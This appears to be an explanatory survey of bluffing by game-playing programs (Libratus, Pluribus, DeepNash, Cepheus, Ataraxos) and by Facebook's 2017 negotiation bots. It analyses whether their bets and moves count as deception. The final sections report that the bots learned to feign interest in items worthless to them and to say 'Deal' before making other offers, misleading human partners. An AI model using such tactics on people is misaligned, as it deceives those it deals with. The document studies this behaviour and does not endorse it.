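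Searching during play made Libratus's late bluffs more precise. A blocker is a card you hold that rules out certain hands for your opponent. Suppose there are three spades on the table and you hold the ace of spades. Your opponent can't have the best flush (five cards of one suit), so if they make a huge bet as though they had it, they are probably bluffing. A professional who had played Claudico told Card Player that this was mainly how they had caught it bluffing. Claudico solved the last round during play, but it grouped hands together to save time, so it treated the ace of spades like the ace of clubs. Libratus told them apart and could consider blockers when choosing which weak hands to bet.

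To measure how much run-time search contributed, Brown and Sandholm played versions of Libratus against their earlier program Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint, with rarely chosen actions removed in the last two rounds | 18 ± 21 |
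| Run-time search, using only bet sizes that Baby Tartanian8 knew | 59 ± 28 |
| Run-time search as in the match | 63 ± 28 |

Libratus's blueprint strategy alone roughly tied with Baby Tartanian8, the previous champion, but adding search during play produced a clear win. Almost all of the gain remained when Libratus used only bet sizes familiar to Baby Tartanian8, so the win did not depend on unfamiliar ones.

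These results measure strength and are little evidence of how often any version bluffed. At equilibrium, a bluff with a hopeless hand typically earns no more than giving up, as the indifference calculation for Kuhn's game showed. So against an opponent that plays close to equilibrium and never adjusts, a program could stop bluffing and lose very little. Stopping would hurt it only against an opponent who noticed and began folding to its strong hands. Consistent with this, removing rare actions seems to have helped against Baby Tartanian8 (second row of the table), although Brown and Sandholm warn that it makes a program more predictable and easier to exploit.

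The professionals did adjust, so the match is a better test of whether Libratus bluffed well. It can't separate the blueprint's contribution from that of run-time search, but there is some evidence that Libratus was hardest to play against when it was searching. The professionals became more aggressive early in the hand as the match went on, and Sandholm told Carnegie Mellon University that they were no doubt avoiding the later rounds, where the program had an advantage.

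Search also affects whether Libratus's bluffs count as intentional. Sahbane and colleagues use the definition of an agent from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2022), which requires that a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. The stored table for the first two rounds does not meet this definition because it is fixed once finished. The run-time solver does, because if the rules stopped opponents from folding, it would calculate during the hand that bluffing was no longer profitable. A late bluff is therefore easier to call intentional than an early one, although an opponent could not tell the difference.

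### Was the bluffing unprompted?

Nobody wrote a rule telling Libratus when to bluff. Brown and Sandholm wrote that its strategy was "not programmed in, but rather generated algorithmically". Its developers did build in random changes to its bet sizes, which Sandholm says in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* make it difficult to play against, but these changes have little to do with which hands it bluffs with.

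Libratus also had no human examples to copy. Brown told Pempus that it "had never seen a human hand of poker". People did influence it in more limited ways. Brown and Sandholm took most of the bet sizes in the simplified game from those the best earlier programs used most often, while an algorithm chose some of the early ones. These sizes limited how large a bluff could be, but the program still had to work out which hands to bluff with and how often. During the match, the professionals' bets determined which gaps Libratus repaired overnight, but it computed the responses itself.

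Libratus did, however, have an incentive to bluff. In the same article where they rule out human data, Brown and Sandholm call bluffing "a necessary feature in any competitive-poker strategy". On Reddit they gave a program that never bluffs as an example of one with a "tell", a habit that gives a player away. They had good reason to expect a strong program to bluff, but Brown told Pempus they were surprised by how much Libratus bet.

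## Pluribus: bluffing against five opponents

In a two-player zero-sum game like the one Libratus played, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns in each seat. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm explain why in their 2019 paper on Pluribus, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*.

Nobody knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium for three or more players, and playing one might not help anyway. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the second problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which players simultaneously choose points on a ring and each wants to be as far from the others as possible. With three players, any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium. Suppose the ring is a clock face. Ann has 12, 4 and 8 o'clock in mind and stands at 12. Ben has 2, 6 and 10 in mind and stands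 at 2. Cara has the same arrangement in mind as Ann but stands at 4. Each has played their part in an equilibrium, yet all three are on the same side of the ring, with Ben between the other two.

With six players, CFR, the algorithm behind both Libratus and Pluribus, has only the weaker guarantee that over a long run of self-play it does about as well as the best single fixed strategy would have done against the same opponents. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beat strong human players, whether or not it played an equilibrium.

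Michael Wellman, a computer scientist outside the project, told Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that it was not clear in advance that this would work. Facebook AI (2019) suggests it helped that poker players have little opportunity to communicate and collude. Diplomacy players spend much of the game doing both, and self-play alone did badly there.

### Looking a few moves ahead

Pluribus's blueprint came from self-play among six copies of the program, which began by playing at random and used no data from human games. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, compared with about 6 million for Libratus's blueprint. Renting the computing power would have cost about $144. People chose the bet sizes the program could consider, based on those that earlier versions of Pluribus tended to use. Pluribus also played differently from human professionals. They usually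 think it a mistake to open a betting round with a bet after calling in the previous one, but Pluribus did this far more often than they do.

The blueprint normally handles the first betting round, and Pluribus searches at every decision after that. Libratus could solve a hand to the end because it had only one opponent. Every extra player multiplies the possibilities, so when several players reach the second round, Pluribus searches only as far as the start of the third, or the second raise if that comes sooner. It estimates what happens afterwards.

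A chess program gives each position at the edge of its search a fixed value. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why that fails when players hide information. Suppose one player chooses first, in secret, and the other then responds. If the first player looks one move ahead and assumes that the response will be rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, every choice has an expected value of zero. Always playing rock then looks as good as any other strategy, but an opponent who notices can win every time by playing paper.

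Bluffing has the same problem. In Kuhn's game, if an opponent holding Q calls an opening bet exactly a third of the time, betting J earns the same as checking it. A search that treated this calling rate as fixed would find that betting every jack is as good as betting one in three.

Pluribus avoids this by letting every player still in the hand, including itself, choose among four ways of playing beyond the point where its search stops. One is the blueprint. The other three each multiply the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If the blueprint folds a certain hand 50% of the time, calls with it 40% and raises 10%, the folding version folds it 83% of the time and the calling version calls with it 77%. A plan that bluffs too often does badly when opponents switch to the calling version, and one that never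 bluffs does badly when they switch to the folding version. Pluribus only simulates these switches and does not adjust to the habits of the people at the table.

Each search took between 1 and 33 seconds on two processors. In the third and fourth rounds, few enough possibilities remained for Pluribus to calculate to the end of the hand.

### Choosing for every hand at once

A player can hold any of 1,326 pairs of private cards. Pluribus tracks the probability that each player, including itself, holds each pair, as judged by an observer who sees only the bets and shared cards (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). Each probability starts at 1/1,326. At the end of each round, Pluribus updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each pair's probability by how likely its computed strategy was to make the observed bets with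 that pair, then rescales the results. It then computes a strategy for all the pairs together, and only afterward picks an action at random, using the probabilities that strategy gives for the cards it actually holds.

In a simplified example, Pluribus has one opponent left. Before its bet in the third round, it could have held any of 40 unbeatable pairs of cards or 120 worthless ones. Its strategy was to bet all the unbeatable hands and a quarter of the worthless ones, so the worthless hands now count as 30. The bet has raised the probability that it has an unbeatable hand from 1/4 to 4/7.

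In the last round the pot is $1,000, and Pluribus can bet $1,000 or check. The opponent has a middling hand that beats only Pluribus's worthless hands, and can call or fold if Pluribus bets. Pluribus always bets its unbeatable hands, so it only has to decide how many of its worthless hands to bet.

| Worthless hands that Pluribus bets | Share of its bets that are bluffs | Opponent's best reply | Average that Pluribus wins |
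|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Fold | $571 |
| All | 3/7 | Call | $714 |
| Two in three | 1/3 | Either | $857 |

If Pluribus never bluffs, its bet reveals an unbeatable hand, so the opponent folds and Pluribus wins only the pot. If it bets every worthless hand, the opponent should always call, winning $2,000 three times in seven and losing $1,000 the other four. If it bets two thirds of them, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding, even if they know Pluribus's exact strategy.

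As in Kuhn's game, the bluffs earn no more than checking would. The profit comes from the unbeatable hands, because at equilibrium the opponent now calls half the time. A program that considered only its own cards would miss this.

Libratus's opponents lost despite having nearly full knowledge of its strategy. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Brown recalls that each day the team gave them a log of the cards Libratus had held in every hand. Players normally see perhaps a third of these.

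Pluribus's play was less balanced than the example. It acted on the strategy from CFR's final round and used the average strategy only to update its probabilities. In Kuhn's game, the latest strategy swung between always betting J and never betting it. Brown and Sandholm accepted the risk of such swings because the average strategy still contains some poor actions that CFR has not fully eliminated, and they judged that Pluribus remained too unpredictable to exploit. Pluribus also assumed, without a theoretical guarantee, that its opponents had been playing as it would have played in their place.

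### Two experiments

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The professionals knew which player was Pluribus. They knew each other only by aliases, but the aliases stayed the same, so they could track everyone's habits. They divided $50,000 according to their results.

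Pluribus won 48 mbb/game, with a standard error of 25. That is about $480 per hundred hands with a big blind of $100. Brown told Science News that elite professionals hope to win roughly that much from weaker players (*Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*). A program that only broke even on average would do this well by luck about three times in a hundred.

These figures include a correction for luck called AIVAT, which estimates how much the cards and Pluribus's own random choices helped or hurt it and subtracts the estimate. Paterson and Sanders (2025), in *Playing the Player*, a white paper about their own poker program, point out that Pluribus lost money before the correction. They wrongly say that AIVAT measures how closely Pluribus followed a perfect version of itself. The correction averages zero even when its estimates are poor, so bad estimates make the result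 noisier without favouring Pluribus. AIVAT cuts the variance by a factor of about nine, so the uncorrected result has a standard error of about 75 mbb/game. A program with a true win rate of 48 mbb/game would show a loss over 10,000 hands about a quarter of the time.

In the other experiment, a single professional played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not collude because they did not know who their opponents were. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson together lost 32 mbb/game. Facebook AI later added Linus Loeliger to the experiment, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker.

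| Professional | Loss to Pluribus (mbb/game) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Elias | 40 | 22 |
| Ferguson | 25 | 20 |
| Loeliger | 5 | 10 |

Loeliger's result is consistent with a tie, so the evidence that Pluribus could beat the very best player is weaker than the evidence that it could beat strong professionals in general. Brown and Sandholm did not measure how much each part of the program contributed, because poker involves so much luck that the experiments would have cost too much. There is therefore no test of Pluribus's blueprint alone, as there was for Libratus.

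### A bluff against Loeliger

Hernandez's 2019 Wall Street Journal article, *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually*, describes one of Pluribus's bluffs bet by bet. Pluribus held the ace and two of clubs and raised to $250. Two players called, making the pot $800. The first three shared cards were the jack of spades, the five of diamonds and the king of clubs, which gave Pluribus nothing. It bet $800, and only Loeliger called. The next card was the three of hearts, so only a four could give Pluribus a straight. It bet $2,400, and Loeliger called again. The last card, the eight of spades, left Pluribus with just an ace, and it bet its remaining $6,550. Loeliger folded a pair of kings, which would have won.

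The opening raise came from the blueprint, and the three later bets came from run-time search. The pot was $7,200 before the last bet. If we ignore the few hands that an ace alone would beat, the bluff makes money when Loeliger folds more than 48% of the hands he might hold at that point. Loeliger had to risk $6,550 to win $13,750, so folding was right unless he put the chance of a bluff above 32%.

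Nobody seems to have published a count of how often Pluribus bluffed, although its developers released the records of the 10,000 hands and *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) converted them to an open format. *Rational AI* (Haaf, Singh and colleagues, 2021) used the records to study how wins and losses affect play, but looked only at the decision to play or fold in the first round.

Counting Pluribus's bluffs would require a rule for what qualifies as one. *Poker Arena* (2026), a test of language models, counts any bet or raise after the first round by a player whose estimated share of the pot is below 35%. But it warns that a deliberate bluff can't be told from a careless bet by the actions alone, so it also uses a language model to judge the player's written reasoning. Pluribus wrote no reasoning, but its computed strategy would show the probability it assigned to betting each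 weak hand.

### Whether a program's bluff is a lie

Pluribus treats a bluff as a way to make an opponent fold, not as a lie, according to a paraphrase of Brown in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*. Brown told the magazine that bluffing is "really about math", not about looking into someone's eyes, as people think. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025), a study of a small poker game, similarly calls programs' bluffs "a byproduct of optimal play, rather than psychological manipulation". The Popular Science article, however, introduces Pluribus as highly advanced at "a key human skill — deception".

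Brown is right that the bluff was not a lie, because a bet has no agreed meaning. But a person who made the same bet would not be lying either, so this has nothing to do with Pluribus being a program.

Although Pluribus arrived at the bluff mathematically, it was still deception by Sobel's measure. In the simplified example above, a check would show the opponent that Pluribus had a worthless hand, while a bet would leave them two-thirds sure that the hand is unbeatable. Pluribus profits when this belief makes the opponent fold.

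The bluff against Loeliger also appears to meet the stricter definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, which requires intent. Loeliger folded, as he would have if he had seen a strong hand, but he would have called if he had seen the ace and two. Pluribus did not act as though it had a strong hand, because its strategy distinguished the ace and two from strong cards. If Loeliger had been certain to give up the pot whatever Pluribus did, betting $6,550 would have gained nothing over checking, so Pluribus bet to make him fold.

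Sahbane and colleagues define intent by comparing whole policies, so bluffing can be intentional even though, in a balanced plan, a bluff with any single worthless hand earns no more than giving up. In the example, a policy that bluffs wins $857 on average, while one that never bluffs wins $571. The intention applies to the plan for all the hands, and the program chooses at random which ones to bluff with.

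In self-play, bets with weak hands earned more than checking did, so CFR led Pluribus to make them more often. The program had no model of Loeliger in particular, and it would have made the same bet, with the same probability, against anyone in that seat who had played the hand the same way. Press descriptions are wrong where they suggest a talent for reading people, as when Hernandez writes that Pluribus's "digital brain realized" it could win with a weak hand by forcing a fold.

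## Programs that bluff without search, and search that does not bluff

Libratus and Pluribus both computed a strategy before play and then searched during it, so we cannot tell from their bluffs alone whether search during play matters for bluffing. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, and Cepheus, which plays a simpler form of poker, bluff without searching during play, choosing their moves from stored policies. Some programs that search before every move never bluff.

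### DeepNash: bluffing with concealed pieces

Stratego is a two-player war game on a ten-by-ten board. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent can see where they stand but not what they are. The players then take turns moving one piece. A piece attacks by moving onto an enemy piece. Both players then reveal the two pieces, and the weaker one leaves the board. Ranks run from 1 for the Spy to 10 for the Marshal, but a Spy that attacks the Marshal captures it. Bombs and the Flag never move, and capturing the enemy Flag wins the game.

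Pluribus had to track only 1,326 possible hands for each player, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) judged in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that no existing search method could cope with this. Their program DeepNash, built at Google's AI company DeepMind, plays from a neural network that takes in the board, what each side has revealed and the last 40 moves, and gives a probability for every legal move.

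DeepNash learned by playing against itself, without any human games. In plain self-play the latest strategy can keep swinging, as it did in Kuhn's game, and CFR's remedy of averaging is impractical when each strategy is a large neural network. DeepNash's learning rule, Regularised Nash Dynamics, instead alters the payoffs so that the latest strategy settles down. It repeats three steps:

1. Pick a reference policy and charge each player for departing from it. A player who takes action *a* pays η log(π(*a*)/π_ref(*a*)), where π(*a*) is the player's own probability of choosing *a*, π_ref(*a*) is the reference probability, and η sets the size of the charge. The opponent receives the payment, so the game stays zero-sum.
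2. Let both players learn in the altered game. An action becomes more likely if it earns more than the player's average, at the rate π(*a*)[*Q*(*a*) − Σ π(*b*)*Q*(*b*)], where *Q*(*a*) is what the action earns. With the charge in place, learning provably settles at a single point.
3. Make that point the new reference policy and start again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the rule with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. The example starts from a reference policy in which both show heads 99.9% of the time, with η = 0.2. Learning settles at 90% heads for the player who wins on a match and 26% for the other. Using those figures as the new reference gives 47% and 39%, and the next round gives 48% and 50%. The sequence provably reaches the equilibrium in games this small, but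 in Stratego the neural network only approximates the three steps.

Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from DeepNash's games against people. In one, DeepNash chased an 8 with an unidentified Scout, a piece of rank 2, as though it were the Marshal. The opponent steered the Scout towards their own Spy, which tried to capture the supposed Marshal and was lost. In another game the unidentified piece was DeepNash's Marshal, but the opponent took its advance for a bluff, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. In the third, DeepNash brought a Scout up to the enemy Marshal, as a player would bring a Spy. A few moves later this allowed DeepNash to capture a 5 that might otherwise have captured and exposed the Scout.

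The Marshal's trick only works on an opponent who expects some strong-looking pieces to be weak, just as opponents call a poker player's good hands because the player sometimes bets bad ones. The Scout's chase was deceptive by Sobel's measure, because a quieter move would have left the opponent with more accurate beliefs. Perolat and colleagues picked these games as illustrations and did not count how often DeepNash bluffed. They say they use words like "bluffing" for convenience, as a human observer would.

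Other positions show that the network had learned the value of concealing its pieces. In one game, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave that move zero probability, apparently because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another, it had lost a 7 and an 8, but the opponent's strongest pieces had been revealed and its own were still hidden. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won.

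DeepNash used some hand-written rules during play. One looked two steps ahead for obvious mistakes. It could rule out a move but never propose one, it affected fewer than 1.5% of turns in the games against people, and it made no significant difference when DeepNash played a copy without it. It is therefore unlikely to be the source of the bluffs.

Another rule, more closely related to deception, assumes for example that a Spy with the chance to attack a known Marshal would take it, so a piece that passes up the chance is not the Spy. According to Perolat and colleagues, the rule mostly helped by tracking what the human could work out about DeepNash's own pieces, which prevented some inconsistent bluffs. So DeepNash had some human help with its bluffing, though nobody told it to bluff.

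DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. On Gravon, a games site, it won 42 of 50 ranked games in April 2022 and came third in the site's rankings. Its developers called this human expert level, but Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, think the result overstates its strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the opponents did not know that they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

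### Cepheus: bluffing from a table

In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, which makes the two-player game small enough to solve almost completely. Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015) that they had done this with CFR+, the faster variant of CFR. They call the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play would not be enough to reliably beat their program, Cepheus. Someone who played it for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and perfectly exploited every weakness, still could not be 95% sure of having an edge after some 61 million hands (University of Alberta, *Poker playing program knows when to fold em*, 2015).

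Cepheus does not look ahead during a hand. It finds its situation in a stored table and folds, calls or raises with the probabilities given there.

A rough calculation shows that Cepheus's table must contain bluffs. Suppose the pot holds 12 big blinds on the last round, where a bet is always 2, and a player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. By the formula used for Libratus's large bets, one bet in eight should be a bluff. The opponent then calls six times in seven, and an unbeatable hand earns about 13.7 big blinds on average. If the player never bluffed, the opponent could fold every middling hand, and the unbeatable hand would earn only 12. A program that held such a hand there once in a thousand deals would lose 1.7 mbb/game by never bluffing, but a perfect opponent could win less than 1 mbb/game from Cepheus over the whole game.

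Bluffs are rarer here than in Libratus's game because the bets are small compared with the pot. The stored policy, the bet sizes and the payoffs explain the bluffs without any run-time search.

### Searching as if everyone could see the cards

Many card-playing programs search in a way that rules out bluffing. They deal the hidden cards at random many times, consistently with the cards they can see. They analyse each deal as though all the cards were face up, then pick the action with the best average result.

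Suppose such a program moves first in Kuhn's game and holds J. Half the sampled deals give the opponent Q and half give K.

| Opponent's card | Betting J, cards face up | Betting J, equilibrium opponent | Checking J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| K | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Average | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The program evaluates each sampled deal as if the cards were face up, so betting J always appears to lose two chips, and the program checks J every time, however many deals it samples. Against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy, betting J does as well as checking, and against one who always folds Q, betting J would lose only half a chip on average.

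The same mistake spoils the program's other decisions. It calculates no gain from betting K, because an opponent who could see the K would fold. When it holds Q and faces a bet, it always calls, because its sampling ignores what the bet suggests and treats J and K as equally likely. If it moves second and bets K when betting and checking look equal, an opponent who bets every K and never bluffs will win an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand from it. An equilibrium strategy in the same seat would win at least 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

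*Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) improved on this kind of search. Monte Carlo tree search plays out many simulated games from the current position and spends more of them on moves that have done well so far. The paper's version groups together the positions that a player cannot tell apart, so the program no longer plans to act on cards it will not see. But the program still holds its actual cards in every simulated game. If it holds J in Kuhn's game, a simulated opponent with Q would only face bets made with J, and would learn to call them all.

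In the doctoral thesis *Monte Carlo Tree Search for games with Hidden Information and Uncertainty*, Whitehouse (2014) concludes that the basic method cannot bluff. This matters little in some games, such as the card game Spades, where a long run of winning cards takes its tricks whether or not opponents know about it. The method plays Spades well enough that a commercial version with more than 2.5 million downloads uses it.

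The search's false assumption that its opponent knew its position mattered much more in a game played on a four-by-four grid, where each player tries to get four marks in a row without seeing the other's marks. When given more than about 1.5 seconds per move, the search performed worse relative to the cruder face-up method. Whitehouse attributes this to the search looking deeply enough to conclude that it could not beat an opponent who knew its position, and then playing at random.

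### What had to be added before bluffing appeared

Whitehouse, with Cowling and Powley, tried to produce bluffing with this search in The Resistance, a game about hidden roles. Two of the five players are spies, and only they know who the spies are. The players vote on a team for each mission, and a spy on the team can sabotage the mission. A spy therefore needs to look innocent long enough to be chosen.

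The main addition was simulating games in which the searching player had a different role. A program playing a spy would also simulate games in which it was not a spy, because the other players have to allow for that possibility. These extra games taught the simulated opponents to respond to someone whose role they did not know. The equivalent in Kuhn's game would be to include deals in which the program holds K. A simulated opponent with Q would then face bets from both J and K, and would have a reason to fold.

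Whitehouse also gave the other players a way to draw conclusions from what they saw. The program counted how often each possible pair of spies had led to a given move in its simulations, and used the counts to update its suspicions. Whitehouse ran 1,000 games for each combination:

| How the spies searched | Did the others infer roles from moves? | Spies' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Own role treated as known to all | No | 71.7% |
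| Own role treated as known to all | Yes | 5.3% |
| All simulations drawn from the others' point of view | Yes | 10.2% |
| Half drawn from the others' point of view, half using the true role | Yes | 11.9% |
| The same, without updating the simulated opponents in the second half | Yes | 9.0% |
| Half and half, plus a rule favouring bluffs | Yes | 37.0% |

Under the rule in the last row, the program considers all the moves that score nearly as well as the best one and plays whichever the search chose most often across every role the player might have had. A spy following this rule tends to act like an innocent player when doing so lowers its score only slightly. Much of the jump to 37% therefore came from a bias that a person wrote into the program. The smaller gains are partly due to extra computing, since these spies ran 40,000 simulated games per decision, compared with 20,000 for the spies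 in the first two rows. Doubling the simulations without the new idea raised the win rate from 5.3% to 7.2%.

When Whitehouse varied the number of simulated games for all players, the rule gave the best results between about 5,000 and 200,000 games per decision. Above that range, the half-and-half search did better than the rule, even though it had no rule favouring bluffing, while the search that treated its role as known stayed weak. Whitehouse takes this as a sign that bluffing can emerge from the search itself. The search needed a lot of computation, as a million simulated games took about ten seconds and a gigabyte of memory for each decision.

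The evidence from Scotland Yard, a harder game, is mixed. One player moves a fugitive around London and mostly hides its location from the pursuers. Allowing for what the pursuers did not know raised the fugitive's win rate from 14.3% to 20.2%, but the bluffing rule left it at 14.9%. Whitehouse suggests that the game has too many possible moves for the search to learn a good model of the opponents, and that the fugitive hides more by keeping many locations possible than by suggesting a false one.

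### Adding search to a network that already bluffs

Sokota and colleagues' program Ataraxos is the strongest Stratego player so far. In 2025 it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Training it cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million or more. Like DeepNash, it has a network trained by self-play, but it also searches before each move.

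The search begins with a second network, which generates guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces. For each candidate move, Ataraxos simulates play from many of these guesses, using the first network to choose moves for both sides. The simulated opponent sees only what a real one would see, so a move that makes a weak piece look strong can score well because of the replies it provokes. Ataraxos then raises the probability of playing the moves that did best.

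Top players who studied its games said that it used some familiar bluffs less often than people do, but also made bluffs that people consider far too risky. They also found its pieces hard to identify from their movements.

Sokota and colleagues tested the network without search in Barrage, a version with eight pieces a side that calls for more bluffing. It won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world. It beat Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. With search, Ataraxos then beat Niemeijer by 31 to 14 with 5 draws, although Niemeijer had already had 50 games to study its style. In the full game, search raised its rating by about 120 points, which would normally mean winning about two games in three against the network alone. These figures measure strength, so they do not show whether search made it bluff more.

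The search also depended on the network's stored policy. When Sokota and colleagues removed the term that keeps the searched strategy close to that policy, the rating fell more than 350 points below that of the network alone, because the search exploited habits of its simulated opponent that other players did not share. Concealment in Stratego begins with the setup, but Ataraxos did not use search there and instead drew each arrangement at random from a trained network.

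Self-play alone has been as successful in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, as in Stratego. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained only on wins and losses that beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

### Is training a kind of search?

Run-time search is neither necessary for bluffing nor enough to produce it. DeepNash and Cepheus bluff without it, and Whitehouse's unmodified spies searched through thousands of simulated games without learning to hide. Whether a program bluffs depends on whether it has computed, before or during play, how opponents who cannot see its hidden information respond to what its actions reveal. This conclusion applies to competitive games in which bluffing can be advantageous. Search may still affect how well or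 how often a program bluffs.

DeepNash's training can fairly be described as a search done before play, since self-play tried a vast number of strategies, kept what worked, and found the bluff that way. Ataraxos makes the line between training and run-time search very thin, because its run-time step is one more training update applied to a single decision.

But if all such optimisation counts as search, then search produced every move these programs make, including the ones that conceal nothing, so it cannot explain why some programs bluff and others do not. For example, a program that optimises its play in Kuhn's game with the cards face up is also searching, and it never bets with the jack.

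The timing also affects where researchers could look for the deception. Ataraxos computes the value of each candidate move before it bluffs, and a researcher could record those values and the simulated replies behind them. DeepNash leaves no such record of why it chased an 8 with a Scout. Training over billions of games shaped that choice, and the finished network only gives the move a probability. Switching off a planner would not stop a program like this from bluffing, because it has no planner.

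By the definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, neither DeepNash's finished network nor Libratus's stored table is an agent. So if anything intended the Scout's chase, it was the system that included the training.

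## Negotiating programs that feigned interest or broke agreements

The programs described so far could mislead opponents only through their bets and moves, but a program that negotiates can also do so through its offers and promises. In 2017 Facebook researchers trained bots to haggle in English over a few small items, and some feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to them. In 2022, the year Cicero appeared, DeepMind studied Diplomacy programs that could make agreements and break them.

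### Haggling over books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which two players divide between five and seven items. Each player sees only what the items are worth to them, which is 10 in total. At least one item is worth something to both, so they cannot both get everything they want. They exchange messages until one declares a deal, and then each records who gets what. Both score zero if the records differ or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

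Nobody can break a deal in this game, because the split ends it. A player can only mislead the other about what they want.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, supplied 5,808 conversations, earning 15 cents for each and another 5 cents for a maximum score. Lewis and colleagues trained a neural network on these conversations to predict, word by word, what a person with given item values would write. The network learned to predict both sides, so it could also simulate a partner's replies. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

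Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of making the network pursue points. One was reinforcement learning, in which the network negotiated repeatedly with a frozen copy of the imitation model. If a conversation earned more points than the recent average, training made the network's words in it more likely, and if not, less likely. The researchers froze the partner because two networks that learned together drifted away from English. To keep the language human, they also kept training the network on the human conversations.

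The other way was a form of run-time search that they called dialogue rollouts. At each turn, the program:

1. samples ten possible messages from the network;
2. has the network write the rest of the conversation, both sides of it, five times for each message;
3. works out its score at the end of each simulated conversation, and multiplies it by the probability the network gives to that deal;
4. sends the message with the highest average.

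Lewis and colleagues tested four versions against the imitation model and against people who thought they were talking to another person. In the scores below, a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Version | Bot's and partner's scores, against the imitation model | Bot's and partner's scores, against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 and 5.5 | 4.7 and 5.8 | 76.5% |
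| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 and 4.2 | 4.3 and 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 and 5.1 | 5.2 and 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 and 4.2 | 4.6 and 4.2 | 57.2% |

Both methods helped a great deal against the imitation model, but much less against people. The version with both was the only one to outscore its human partners, yet its own average of 4.6 was no better than the imitation model's 4.7. When it reached a deal, it outscored its partners 8.0 to 7.1, but more than two in five of its negotiations with people failed. The bots tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often chose to leave with nothing rather than give in. Neither training nor rollouts prepared the bots for this, because the simulated partner gave in more easily. *The Misrepresentation Game*, by Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, lists concern for fairness and lying among the ways in which people differ from standard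 negotiating algorithms.

### Interest in worthless books

In one conversation, the two hats were worth five points each to the version with both methods, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. It offered the person the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and gave up the rest. The person accepted, and the bot scored 10 to the person's 6.

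Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of their agents feigning interest in items they did not value, and concluded that the agents had "learnt to deceive" without anybody designing them to. Park and colleagues include the agents in their survey as an example of learned deception.

The bot's first offer was misleading by Sobel's measure, because it suggested that the books mattered to the bot, and an offer to take only the hats would not have. But the bot did not lie, since it never said what the books were worth. It is also unclear how much the bot gained, because the person might have accepted the second offer if the bot had made it first. The person did make a false statement when refusing the first offer, saying the ball would give them nothing when it was worth two points to them.

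The human conversations may also have contained feigned interest. In its announcement of the bots, Facebook described the tactic as something "that people use regularly", but also said that the bot had discovered it. Lewis and colleagues describe the people in their data as "generally honest", which allows for exceptions. They did not report how often each version of the bot feigned interest, or how often people did. The human data include each person's item values, so researchers could count how often people asked for items that were worthless to them and later conceded them. Without that count, we can't rule out that the imitation model had already learned the tactic.

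Human data probably supplied both the wording of requests for worthless items and the trusting response to them, and optimizing for points then selected the combination. Rollouts only choose among ten messages that the network proposes, so the network must already have given some probability to such requests, whether it copied them from people or had only loosely learned to match requests to values. Reinforcement learning and rollouts would then have favoured these requests when they led to good deals with a simulated partner, which was trained on the same human conversations. If people in the data took a request as a sign that the item mattered, and gave something in return for a concession, the simulated partner would have done so too.

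The version with both methods also sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a different offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people in the data usually wrote these words near the end of a conversation, after which their partners rarely kept haggling. In simulations with such partners, the words would help get the program's offer accepted. Real partners found the habit frustrating.

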